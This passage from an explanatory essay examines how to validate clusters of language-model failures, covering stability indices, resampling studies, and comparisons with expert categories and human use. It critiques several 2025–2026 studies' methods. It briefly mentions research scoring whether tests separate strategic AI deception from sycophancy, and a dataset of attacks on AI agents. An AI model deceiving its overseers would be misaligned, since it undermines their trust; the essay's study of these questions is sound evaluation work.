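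A comparison with human classification provides better support. The paper that introduced MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test, includes a manual classification of GPT-4o's mistakes. ErrorMap, run on the same test, produced five categories with a similar distribution, although two of them correspond to a single category in the manual analysis. So the method can recover distinctions that human readers also draw. But ErrorMap and the human readers could both be dividing a continuum at the same conventional points.

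ErrorAtlas is still useful for a constructive aim, such as comparing two versions of a model, because that requires only consistent categories. The researchers used them to show that Gemini 1.5 Pro makes far fewer computation errors than the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash. Testing the realist claim would require a different but inexpensive experiment. The evaluator could remove the ban on overlap, let the model assign every category that applies to each failure, and count how many failures get more than one. If most get only one, the boundaries are probably more than a product of the prompt.

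## Whether the clusters are stable

When an algorithm divides a continuum into groups, the boundaries may stay the same on every run or change. Evaluators often test clusters by checking this, because it requires neither correct answers nor a theory of what a good cluster looks like. They change something that shouldn't matter, such as which failures are in the log, then cluster again and compare the results.

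Passing a stability test is weaker evidence that a cluster is meaningful than it seems, because many of these tests change very little and an algorithm can make the same mistake every time.

### Measuring agreement

The Jaccard index compares two versions of one cluster. It is the number of items in both versions divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose one run splits the eight invented failures by topic into medicine (A, B, C, D) and code (E, F, G, H). A second run groups D, the treatment plan without a blood test, with the code failures. The medical cluster keeps three of its four original members, so its Jaccard index is 3/4 = 0.75.

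The Rand index compares two whole partitions by the share of item pairs on which they agree. They agree on a pair if both put the two items in the same cluster or both put them in different clusters. Eight failures form 28 pairs. Both runs put the two failures in the same cluster for nine pairs and in different clusters for twelve, so the Rand index is 21/28 = 0.75.

Unrelated partitions also agree on many pairs by chance, especially if they have many small clusters and so keep most pairs apart. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this. Let $N$ be the number of pairs, $T_1$ and $T_2$ the numbers of pairs that each partition puts together, and $T_{12}$ the number that both put together:

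$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{T_{12}-T_1T_2/N}{\tfrac12(T_1+T_2)-T_1T_2/N}$$

The result is 1 for identical partitions and averages 0 for random partitions with the same cluster sizes. It can also be negative, as when the split by topic meets the split by cause:

| Comparison | $T_1$, $T_2$ | $T_{12}$ | Expected by chance | Rand | Adjusted Rand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, before and after moving D | 12, 13 | 9 | 5.57 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
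| Topic against cause | 12, 12 | 4 | 5.14 | 0.43 | −0.17 |

Moving one failure in eight to another cluster halves the adjusted score. The splits by topic and by cause agree slightly less than they would by chance.

### Resampling

Levine and Domany, in *Resampling Method For Unsupervised Estimation Of Cluster Validity*, imagine a scientist who records the weight and shade of her mice. She finds two clusters with a gap between them and concludes that she has two types of mice. In fact the mice come from a single population whose measurements form a figure eight with a narrow neck, and the gap is an accident of her sample. A second sample would probably have no gap, but she has only one, so Levine and Domany create new samples from it:

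1. Cluster the full data.
2. Draw many random subsets, each with perhaps two thirds of the items.
3. Cluster each subset with the same settings.
4. Take the pairs of neighboring items that are in the subset, and count how often the subset's clusters treat a pair as the full clustering did.
5. Repeat with other settings, and look for settings where the agreement peaks.

They warn that some peaks are trivial. Putting everything in one cluster is perfectly stable, and so is giving every item its own.

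The result of a stability test also depends on the size of the subsets. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) explains that very small subsets can destroy the structure the evaluator is looking for, while very large ones return the same clusters each time, whatever the data look like. Scores for different numbers of clusters are also hard to compare, because instability tends to rise with the number of clusters even when the data have no real clusters.

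An average over the whole partition can hide one bad cluster among several good ones. Christian Hennig, the statistician who distinguished realist from constructive clustering, has a method that scores each cluster separately. According to R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, the software clusters each new sample, finds the new cluster most similar to the original one, and averages the Jaccard indices over all samples. R Documentation's *clusterboot* gives these rules of thumb:

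| Mean Jaccard index | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | highly stable |
| 0.75 or more | stable |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | a pattern, but it is doubtful which items belong to it |
| below 0.6 | not to be trusted |
| 0.5 or less | dissolved |

The rules apply to bootstrap samples, which are as large as the original but drawn with replacement, so some failures appear more than once and more than a third are missing. A change of only a few members can move a small cluster across these thresholds. A cluster of ten failures that loses two members scores 0.80, but if it also gains one, it scores 8/11 = 0.73.

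*Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)* (Wycik, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether clusters generalize as well as whether they are stable, because simple partitions can be stable without being informative. To measure stability, the software draws two subsamples, clusters both, and computes the adjusted Rand index on the items they share. To test generalization, it trains a classifier on the clusters of one subsample and uses it to assign the left-out items to clusters. The clusters generalize if these assignments match a fresh clustering of the same items.

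CARVE did well in experiments. On a data set of 5,000 bone marrow cells of 14 known types, it chose ten clusters. Their agreement with the known types, measured by the adjusted Rand index, was 0.78 when CARVE used stability and 0.84 when it used generalizability. Partitions chosen using the silhouette and three similar scores reached at most 0.63.

However, all the simulated data sets contained five clusters, and the software could choose only from three to seven, so the simulations don't test what happens when there are no clusters. The simplest such case is failures spread evenly along a line, and generalizability wouldn't help detect it. K-means with k = 2 would split any large sample near the middle. The classifier would learn that split, and the left-out failures would split there too, so both scores would be almost perfect.

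Another of their examples uses stem cells that biologists collected on days 0, 2, 4 and 7 of development. Stability did not clearly favor any number of clusters, but generalizability favored four, which matched the four collection days. The cells develop continuously, so the groups may exist largely because nobody collected cells on the days in between. Similarly, an evaluator who tests an assistant only under slight, moderate and heavy pressure may find three clusters that pass every resampling test.

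### Wrong but stable

Stability is also a poor guide to the number of clusters. In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál studied methods that, like k-means, look for the partition that minimizes some sum. They proved that such a method is stable on large enough samples if a single partition minimizes the sum for the whole population.

In a large sample, the sum used to score a partition is close to its value for the population, so the best partition of the sample must be nearly the best for the population. If there is only one best partition, any partition nearly as good resembles it, so any two large samples give almost the same clusters, whether or not those clusters are real.

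For points spread evenly along a line, k-means has only one best partition for each k, which divides the line into k equal intervals. K-means is therefore stable on this line for every k. An evaluator who uses stability to choose the number of failure modes could settle on 2, 5 or 12.

Ben-David and colleagues also give an example with two real groups. The points are spread evenly from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, and the user asks for three clusters, one too many. K-means has to split one of the groups. If they are equally large, splitting either is equally good, so k-means splits the left group in some samples and the right group in others. This is the instability people hope to see when k is wrong.

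But if the right group has 51 percent of the points, splitting it gives an average squared distance of 0.823, compared with 0.843 for splitting the left one. With enough data, k-means will split the right group every time, and three clusters will look perfectly stable. Real failures are rarely divided evenly enough to prevent this.

A clustering can be stable even if it has too few clusters. In an example that von Luxburg discusses, the data has three groups, two of them close together, and k-means with k = 2 always merges those two. With model failures, dosage errors and errors about drug interactions might always form one cluster, and programming errors the other.

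These results depend on having a lot of data and an algorithm that finds the best partition. With a few hundred failures, near ties between partitions can make the clusters change from sample to sample, and k-means can stop at different solutions depending on where it starts. Von Luxburg therefore advises rejecting completely unstable clusters, but not assuming that the most stable of several stable solutions is the best.

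In *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off*, Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues (2020) propose a partial remedy. They add random noise to the points, because resampling a large data set changes almost nothing. If a boundary between clusters runs through a crowded region, the noise pushes many points across it. They also require that no cluster has a stable partition inside it, so their score is the stability of the clusters minus the average stability of further splits within them.

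Clustering the members of each cluster again would catch the two merged medical groups, because they separate reliably when clustered on their own. An evaluator can easily do the same with the members of a supposed failure mode. But this method can detect only differences that the representation contains.

### What else can change

Resampling the failures is only one of the possible tests:

| What the evaluator changes | What unstable clusters would suggest |
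|---|---|
| The failures in the sample | They depend on a few cases or accidental gaps |
| The random seed | The algorithm has several solutions that are about equally good |
| The settings, such as the minimum cluster size | The data have groups at several scales, or none |
| The representation | They follow the features that the evaluator chose |
| The model that describes or names the failures | They partly reflect that model's vocabulary |
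| The set of models tested | They describe this set of models, not failures in general |

A high score on the first of these tests is not evidence of high scores on the last three. Saban's *FailureScope* is useful for seeing the difference because it reports results for most of the tests.

Saban started with 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 that at least one of four recent models failed. The four were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. Each task's position combines its text embedding $s$ with its row of passes and fails $b$, both scaled to length 1:

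$$z=[\,\alpha s \,\Vert\, (1-\alpha)\,b\,]$$

Saban set the weight $\alpha$ to 0.1. This multiplies squared distances in the text by 0.01 and squared distances in the pass/fail rows by 0.81, so the pass/fail distances count 81 times as much.

For the stability test, Saban resampled the tasks 50 times and obtained a mean adjusted Rand index of 0.99. That is close to perfect, but the embedding stayed fixed throughout. The clusters evidently don't depend on which of the 1,253 tasks are in the sample. They do depend on the weight:

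| Weight on text | Clusters | Silhouette | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.21 | 20.3% |
| 0.1 (chosen) | 25 | 0.119 | 3.0% |
| 0.3 | 14 | 0.28 | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 0.15 | 26.2% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 0.08 | 16.4% |
| 1 | 15 | 0.09 | 45.2% |

The number of clusters ranges from 8 to 25 across the six weights. Saban writes that he chose the weight by its silhouette score, but three of the other five weights score higher. The chosen weight leaves the fewest tasks as noise, which may be a good reason to prefer it. Even so, each weight gives a different number of failure modes for these models.

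The treatment of missing data matters about as much. Saban had no result for 55.2 percent of the combinations of task and model, and filled each gap with the model's average. Filling the gaps with zeros instead gives 10 clusters and a silhouette of 0.774. Using the model's average gives the lowest silhouette of the five treatments Saban compares.

A rerun for another test gave 23 clusters instead of 25. Saban attributes the difference to HDBSCAN's sensitivity to the random seed, but the seed was fixed, and HDBSCAN makes no random choices in the steps described earlier. UMAP or a change of software seems a more likely cause. The change from 25 to 23 clusters may involve only a handful of tasks. Saban doesn't report the adjusted Rand index between the two runs, which would show how closely their groupings agree.

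Raising the minimum cluster size from 5 to 30 appears to have little effect, since the number of clusters stays between 7 and 10. These counts precede a final step in which Saban splits the largest cluster, of 278 tasks, in two, but that step would turn the nine clusters at the chosen setting into ten, not 25. The paper's pseudocode compresses the data with PCA, a simpler method than UMAP, so this test may have used a different version of the pipeline.

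Huang and colleagues also varied HDBSCAN's settings, trying five values each for the minimum cluster size and the number of neighbors. For every pair of failures, they computed the share of settings that put both in the same cluster. Among pairs that were clustered together at least once, the mean share was between 0.55 and 0.82 for four tested models. They conclude that their method "is not sensitive to specific clustering parameter choices".

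That is a generous reading of 0.55, because two failures that share a cluster under at least one setting are, on average, not together under nearly half of the settings. Huang and colleagues were right to leave out pairs that are never together, since including them would have changed what the average measures. But the average can be high either because clusters persist or because they merge. If every setting put all the failures in one cluster, it would be 1. Merging could have happened, because they tried minimum cluster sizes up to 15, while the average cluster in their main results has 11 to 14 members for the four models they list. At a minimum of 15, a typical cluster has to merge with another or become noise.

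### A test with fixed labels

A silhouette of 0.119 is low, so Saban tested whether it could have come from chance. The test, which used the rerun with 23 clusters and a silhouette of 0.140, went as follows:

1. Keep every task's cluster label from the real data.
2. Shuffle each model's passes and fails among the tasks, separately for each model. Every model keeps its overall pass rate, but models no longer tend to fail on the same tasks.
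3. Rebuild the positions and compute the silhouette with the old labels.
4. Repeat 1,000 times.

The shuffled data had an average silhouette of −0.085, and none of the 1,000 shuffles reached 0.140. This gives a p-value of about 0.001.

The weakness is in the first step, where the algorithm fitted the labels to the real data. Nobody refitted them to the shuffled data, so the real data have an advantage even if they contain no groups. The whole numbers from 1 to 8 are evenly spaced, with no groups, yet they pass the same kind of test. Split in the middle, they have a silhouette of 0.54. If someone shuffles the numbers but keeps the labels, only the original split and the same split with the labels swapped score that high. This happens in about one of every 35 shuffles, so the p-value is about 0.03. For the numbers from 1 to 20, it would be about 0.00001.

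A fair test would recluster the data after each shuffle. Saban writes that 1,000 repetitions would have taken most of the experimental budget without changing the conclusion. But 99 repetitions would be enough to reach a p-value of 0.01, and 1,253 points is a small dataset to cluster.

### Difficulty and marking errors

Even a fair version of this test could not rule out a simpler explanation, that the clusters mostly reflect how hard the tasks are. Suppose there are three models, one weak, one average and one strong. Only the weak model fails the easy tasks, the weak and average models fail the medium tasks, and all three fail the hard tasks. The rows of passes and fails then form three perfect clusters, one for each level of difficulty, which mix subjects and survive any resampling. Shuffling each model's results separately would destroy these clusters, so the test would reject chance,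 and the evaluator might mistake the three levels of difficulty for three failure modes.

Saban's data are vulnerable to this because all four recent models failed the same 836 of the 1,253 tasks, so their results on those tasks can't be used to distinguish one kind of failure from another. That leaves the other fourteen models, but twelve of them are older and have no results for three of the benchmarks.

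The problem is greatest for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises that supplies 453 of the 836 tasks. For all 453, the twelve older models' entries are filled-in averages. Only the entries for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini can vary from task to task, so these tasks have at most four different rows. Tasks with identical rows will stay together in almost any resample, which makes an adjusted Rand index of 0.99 weaker evidence that the clusters are stable. Any finer division among these tasks has to come from the text.

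Missing results could also explain why the clusters mix exam questions with programming exercises, which Saban takes as a sign that they capture something deeper than subject. Some exam questions also lack results for the older models. If the other six models failed both an exam question and a Python exercise, the two have the same row whether or not the failures have anything in common.

To check how far the clusters reflect difficulty, Saban could simulate tasks that differ only in difficulty and cluster them. Some of the real clusters would not fit such a simulation, but their failure patterns are worrying. In a cluster about business governance, the four recent models failed between 93 and 100 percent of the tasks, while the much older Llama 3 70B failed 7 percent.

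Faulty marking seems the most likely explanation. The exam questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. All four recent models failed 356 of the 500 questions, or 71 percent. Four models guessing independently would all be wrong on only about 32 percent. Strong models that do worse than guessing have probably given answers that the marking software couldn't read. All four also failed 91 percent of the basic Python exercises.

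If that is right, many of the 1,253 "failures" are correct answers, and the clusters partly reflect errors in the marking software. Resampling can't reveal such an error because the marking is equally wrong in every sample. Saban does suspect the same problem in a smaller data set of dialogues, where one cluster consists of 21 tasks that GPT-5.4 almost always failed and the four other models always passed.

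The dialogue clusters have a silhouette of 0.92, far higher than 0.119. With five models and no text, though, there are only 32 possible rows of passes and fails. Many dialogues share the same row, and identical points make very tight clusters. In a third data set, on attacks against AI agents, Saban's three clusters come from just nine points. Saban describes the method's "stability across all three regimes" as the main evidence that it generalizes, but this means only that the method returned clusters in three kinds of data, since the clusters are different in each.

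### Leaving out a model

FailureScope's more demanding test checks whether the clusters are informative about a model that wasn't used to form them. For each of the 18 models, Saban built the clusters from the other 17. Saban then used the held-out model's answers to a limited number of tasks to estimate its failure rate in every cluster and rank the clusters from weakest to strongest.

The next table compares the estimated ranking of the clusters with the true one using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of cluster pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, so a perfect match scores 1 and random guessing averages 0.

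| Tasks answered | Random choice | Spread over benchmarks | Most uncertain tasks | Spread over clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 250 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

In Saban's headline result, spreading 50 tasks over clusters scores 0.81, against 0.34 for choosing them at random. The margin over choosing uncertain tasks is much smaller, and the 95 percent intervals overlap (0.81 ± 0.13 and 0.66 ± 0.07). At 100 tasks, spreading them over benchmarks, which requires no clustering, does slightly better than spreading them over clusters. The score for clusters also falls to 0.74 at 100 tasks. More data shouldn't make an estimate worse, so the peak at 50 may be partly luck.

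A larger problem is that the clusters define the ranking that every method has to recover. Choosing tasks from every cluster is naturally a good way to estimate each cluster's failure rate, but it would also work if tasks were grouped by the day of the week they were written, provided the failure rates differed. The result can help someone who already accepts the clusters test a new model with fewer tasks, but it gives no reason to accept them.

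Saban also copied the results of the most similar model to predict in which clusters a held-out model would fail more than half the tasks. The predictions had an average AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote among the other models. The AUC is the chance that a cluster where the model mostly fails gets a higher predicted failure rate than one where it doesn't. This is better evidence that the clusters are not arbitrary, since they carry over to a model that didn't help to form them. But clusters that reflected only task difficulty would carry over too, as would clusters caused by a marking error that affects several models.

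The clusters seem to depend on which models are included. With only ten tasks, the rank correlation is 0.94 if the tested model helped to form the clusters and 0.33 if it didn't. Part of this gap is expected, because clusters formed with a model's own results will suit that model. Saban leaves a proper study of this dependence to future work. The held-out tests already involve 18 versions of the clusters, each formed without one model, so computing the adjusted Rand index between them would be an easy first step.

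### Stable names

An evaluator reports a cluster's name, not its list of members, and the name can change while the members stay the same. Saban had GPT-5.4-nano relabel an earlier set of 15 clusters from the same examples GPT-5.4 had used to name them. The two models' labels matched on the type of failure for 11 of the 15 clusters. GPT-5.4 labeled the other four as failures of reasoning, while GPT-5.4-nano labeled them as gaps in knowledge.

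Those labels lead to different repairs. The smaller model judged ten tasks from each cluster and rated only 54.7 percent as fitting the cluster's original label. The figure was 93.3 percent for arithmetic and 30 percent for the parts of the largest cluster.

Changing the model that writes the test questions can also change the number of clusters. Huang and colleagues found 6 clusters of failures for Gemini 2.5 Flash when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions and 11 when Llama 3.3 70B did. For GPT-5.2 they found 10 both times, though the clusters themselves may have differed.

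*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) directly tests the stability of the list of failure modes. The method first groups similar problems, such as algebra questions. A language model then compares wrong solutions with correct ones and describes the recurring errors, and Yang keeps five per group. Yang then changes the problems to make each error more or less likely, and uses the Shapley value to measure how much each error contributes to wrong answers. An error's Shapley value is its average effect on correctness when added to every possible combination of the other errors.

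Yang repeated the whole procedure on samples of 5, 10, 20 and 40 problems from six groups, three times for each size. The Jaccard index, applied here to lists of failure modes instead of cluster members, averaged between 0.59 and 1.00. Two lists of five score 4/6 = 0.67 if they share four entries and 3/7 = 0.43 if they share three, so the lowest averages correspond to lists with three or four entries in common. Larger samples didn't reliably raise the average, which in algebra was 0.59 with both 5 and 40 problems.

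The order of importance was much less stable. Average Kendall's tau ranged from 0.00 to 0.71, and with 40 problems it was between 0.33 and 0.44 in all six groups. A tau of 0.4 means that about 70 percent of pairs are in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. Yang concludes that the method identifies failure modes reliably from 10 to 20 problems. That fairly describes the lists in some groups, but a developer deciding what to repair first needs a reliable order.

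Some of the overlap between lists may also come from the model that writes them. A language model prompted for common algebra mistakes would probably list misapplied formulas even without being shown any wrong solutions. Yang could measure this by having the model list the five most likely errors for each group before it is shown any failures, then computing the Jaccard index between that list and the ones based on real failures. If the index were also around 0.6 or 0.7, a developer would learn little from the stable lists about the model that failed.

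## Whether the clusters match expert categories and help people

To find out what stable clusters mean, an evaluator has to compare them with something outside the clustering, such as categories that experts drew up or the decisions of people who have learned about the clusters.

### Validity depends on the interpretation

Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests, because nobody can observe a personality directly. In the tradition of Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 work, a measure has construct validity to the degree that it supports appropriate inferences about an underlying attribute. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies this tradition to AI.

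Validity is a property of an inference, so the same scores can support one conclusion but not another. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) object to inferring general reasoning ability from a model's high scores on graduate-level exam questions. Those scores may still be good evidence of how the model will do on similar exams.

It is just as incomplete to call a cluster valid without adding what for. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of validity for tests of language models, and three of them carry over to clusters. Suppose an evaluator has named a cluster "pleases the user":

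| Kind of validity | Question about the cluster | Evidence against the name |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Do experts put these failures together? | Experts divide them among several categories |
| Discriminant | Is the cluster distinct from topic, difficulty and wording? | Nearly all the failures are about medicine, and so are few others |
| Predictive | Does membership predict anything new? | The model gives neutral users the same wrong answers |

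Comparing physics solutions with graders' scores tested convergent validity, and FailureScope's rankings for held-out models tested predictive validity. Discriminant validity is tested less often, even though topic and difficulty explain many clusters at least as well as the clusters' names do.

### Concept or score format

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran convergent and discriminant tests on 56 benchmarks (sets of test questions with a scoring rule), using results from 53 models. They labeled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. Two benchmarks for the same concept should rank the models in a similar order, and benchmarks for different concepts should produce less similar rankings.

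Labels often did not predict which benchmarks would agree. Knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other. Many safety benchmarks with the same label hardly agreed at all, although this may be because a concept like bias has several independent parts.

Desai and colleagues then clustered the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal by how similarly they rank the models. The clusters mostly reflected how the benchmarks were scored rather than which ability they tested. For example, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark clustered with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal benchmarks on which a language model judges free-form answers. In a regression predicting the agreement between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format, the coefficient was 0.28 for format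 and 0.14 for concept. When the researchers classified format only by whether a language model judged the answers, the coefficients were 0.53 for format and −0.06 for concept.

The researchers also tested individual labels. For a benchmark $b$, they subtracted its average correlation with its own concept from its average correlation with a rival concept, ignoring the signs:

$$\Delta(b)=\overline{|\rho(b,\text{rival})|}-\overline{|\rho(b,\text{own})|}$$

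A positive value favors the rival. The accuracy score of BBQ, a popular test of social bias, had a value of 0.15 in favor of reasoning. One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. The label of OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, did well against three rivals, with values between −0.62 and −0.52.

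An evaluator could do the same subtraction for a cluster of failures, using difficulty or topic as the rival explanation. Desai and colleagues didn't remove the effect of general ability, which can make all capability benchmarks look alike, much as difficulty can produce clusters among passes and fails. Other rival explanations matter in safety research too. The scoring rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers, for instance, whether a test distinguishes strategic deception from sycophancy, and whether the model could have produced the result through memorization or by simply following instructions.

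### Eight ways a kitchen robot fails

The robot study by Gupta and colleagues is one of the few that compare automatic failure clusters with categories experts had already defined. They used RoboFail, a dataset of 100 simulated and 30 real videos of robots failing at kitchen tasks. It includes eight failure modes defined by experts and an expert's reason for each failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro explained each failure, and another language model, o4-mini, sorted the explanations into named clusters.

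To compare the clusters with the experts' modes, a language model rated the similarity $S_{ij}$ of every cluster $i$ to every expert mode $j$ on a scale from 0 to 1. With $L$ clusters and $N=8$ expert modes, the scores are

$$\mathrm{CP}=\frac1L\sum_{i}\max_j S_{ij},\qquad \mathrm{TC}=\frac1N\sum_{j}\max_i S_{ij},\qquad \mathrm{SAS}=\frac{2\cdot\mathrm{CP}\cdot\mathrm{TC}}{\mathrm{CP}+\mathrm{TC}}$$

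Cluster precision (CP) is high if every cluster resembles some expert mode. Taxonomy coverage (TC) is high if every expert mode resembles some cluster. The semantic alignment score (SAS) is their harmonic mean, so it is low if either is low.

The comparison method was BERTopic, which clusters embeddings of the same explanations and lists typical words for each cluster. In a second version, a language model also named BERTopic's clusters.

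| Method | Precision | Coverage | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTopic | 0.785 | 0.625 | 0.696 |
| BERTopic with names from a language model | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Gupta and colleagues, average of four single runs | 0.818 | 0.900 | 0.849 |
| Gupta and colleagues, several runs reconciled | 0.920 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

A single run of the new method scores slightly below BERTopic with good cluster names. The new method's advantage comes from reconciling several runs, which Gupta and colleagues didn't try with BERTopic.

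The scores are also lenient. BERTopic returned four clusters, which the language model named "Robot planning failures", "Robot task failures", "Robot action errors" and "Flawed robot plans". Gupta and colleagues reasonably call these clusters broad and overlapping, yet the clusters reach a coverage of 0.875 on eight expert modes. This can happen because the formula lets one vague cluster count as a match for several modes. A single cluster called "robot failures" with a similarity of 0.8 to each of the eight modes would score 0.8 on all three measures.

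The formulas compare only the categories, not the failures in them, so a taxonomy with perfect category names could score 1 even if every video were in the wrong category. Gupta and colleagues therefore tested separately how well o4-mini assigns explanations to the finished clusters. Its F1 score, which accounts for both wrong and missed assignments, was 85.5 percent, compared with 32.4 percent for choosing the cluster with the most similar embedding.

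That test starts from the explanations, and the model judge accepted only 76 percent of them in simulation and 57 percent on real robots. If a robot dropped a pot because of a poor grip but the explanation attributes the drop to bad planning, the failure will be clustered under planning errors no matter how well the later stages work. If we treat the F1 score as a rough accuracy, about 65 percent of simulated failures (0.76 × 0.855) and 48 percent of real ones would have both a correct explanation and the right cluster. Some failures with a wrong explanation would still reach the right cluster by chance, because the clusters are broad.

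Similarity to the experts' wording was a poor indicator of whether an explanation was right. On the real videos, explanations from another model, Cosmos-Reason1, had embeddings closer to those of the experts' explanations than Gemini's did (0.69 compared with 0.63), but the judge accepted only 13 percent of Cosmos-Reason1's explanations.

### Using the robot clusters

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the clusters are useful. They clustered failures from 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses, and from collisions of a small robot in simulated offices. They then gave the list of failure modes to a language model that monitors new recordings and predicts failures. The table compares F1 scores for this monitor with and without the list.

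| Recordings | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, same dataset | 54.1 | 71.4 |
| Driving, different dataset | 69.6 | 77.9 |
| Indoor robot, same building | 67.4 | 77.2 |
| Indoor robot, different building | 40.5 | 50.0 |

The monitor improved in all four cases and warned about 0.14 seconds earlier for cars and 0.45 seconds earlier for the robot. This shows that a list of failure modes helps, but another list might have helped as much. The driving clusters closely match a typology of crash situations from the US Department of Transportation, and Gupta and colleagues cite this match as support for their method because they gave the model no labels. However, the typology dates from 2007, so o4-mini may well have learned it in training. If pasting the published typology into the prompt worked equally well, clustering the videos would be unnecessary.

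A second experiment used the clusters to decide where to collect more training data, for example near featureless walls and thin objects. After training on 40,000 additional samples from such places, the robot's failure rate fell from 46 to 18 percent. The same number of samples collected evenly across the environment reduced it only to 34 percent. This is the study's best evidence, because whether the robot collides doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. It would be stronger with a third group of samples, collected wherever the robot had crashed before, without any clustering, because the clusters may have helped mainly by identifying the crash sites.

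Even so, the developer got a safer robot. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly allows that benchmarks can be useful for detecting an intervention's effect even when they are unsuitable as labels for a broad capability.

### Slice discovery

None of these tests involved people reading the clusters and drawing conclusions. Computer vision researchers had already studied that step using slice discovery algorithms, which look for groups of images that share a theme and on which a model does badly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave such groups to 15 computer science students, who each wrote 12 hypotheses about where an object detector fails, such as that it misses broccoli on pizza.

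The researchers then looked for new photos that fit each hypothesis. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the detector's accuracy on these photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photos of the same object in general. They could test 136 of the 180 hypotheses, because the others had too few matching photos.

| Images shown to the students | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
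| Groups from PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Groups from Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's lead over random mistakes was statistically significant. Hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when the group looked coherent. When at least 15 of a group's 20 images fit the student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all hypotheses from the two algorithms.

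This is probably because the algorithms search for errors. Suppose a detector misses 30 percent of all giraffes and the same share of giraffes behind fences. In 200 photos of giraffes behind fences, it misses 60. An algorithm can select 20 of those 60, and fences will seem to be the cause because every photo in the group shows a fence and a missed giraffe.

Failure clustering is even more prone to this mistake because evaluators usually cluster only failures. Any subject that users often ask about will produce a coherent cluster, even if the model handles it better than average. Evaluators also need the model's successes to tell whether it fails unusually often on that subject.

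The students also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups. They gave three different descriptions for 30 percent. Johnson and colleagues recommended tools that show people counterexamples. Methods for language models have since moved in this direction. For example, Huang and colleagues show correctly answered questions to the model that names their clusters.

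### Teaching people when a model fails

In 2023 Hussein Mozannar and colleagues clustered a language model's mistakes, had another model describe the clusters, and taught the descriptions to people. Those people then answered exam questions with the first model's help, but the training didn't make their answers more accurate. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* investigates why.

They first checked whether there was anything to teach. If a group of questions contains $w$ wrong and $c$ correct answers, and the model gave $W$ wrong answers in total, then

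$$\text{coverage}=\frac{w}{W},\qquad \text{error ratio}=\frac{w}{c}$$

A group is worth teaching if it contains a good share of the errors and the model fails on it often. The researchers required an error ratio of at least 0.5, or at least one wrong answer in three. They sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the educational standard each one tests, and found patterns for both models. Five standards met the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo and contained 37.6 percent of its errors. Only one met it for the stronger GPT-4o, and it contained 11.2 percent of that model's errors. On the mathematics part of MMLU, every subject met the threshold, which showed only that GPT-3.5-turbo was bad at mathematics.

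Next, they tested whether automatic methods find these known patterns. Two methods use only prompts. Direct shows GPT-4o all the questions the tested model got wrong, while D5 contrasts them with questions it got right. The other two cluster embeddings. IntegrAI is the method of Mozannar and colleagues. Mapper Graphs links overlapping clusters into a network and merges neighbors that contain many errors. A language model, o3-mini, rated how well the best description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect).

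| Method | School standards (range over tested models) | MMLU mathematics | MMLU health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.86–3.92 | 4.47 | 3.50 |
| D5 | 2.40–3.43 | 2.93 | 2.83 |
| IntegrAI | 3.00–3.13 | 2.40 | 2.67 |
| Mapper Graphs | 3.00–3.67 | 4.53 | 1.67 |

The researchers consider a score of 4 good enough for teaching and warn that a 3 can mislead. None of IntegrAI's scores is close to 4. One of its descriptions, "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", would fit almost any mathematics question. But clustering itself isn't clearly the cause of the low scores, because Mapper Graphs has both the best and the worst score in the table.

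This should have been an easy test for clustering. The known patterns are school subjects and skills, and embeddings represent subject matter well. The score also ignores false alarms, since it counts only the best match for each known pattern. A method that struggles to recover topics under these conditions is unlikely to recover the causes of failures, though the study did not test this.

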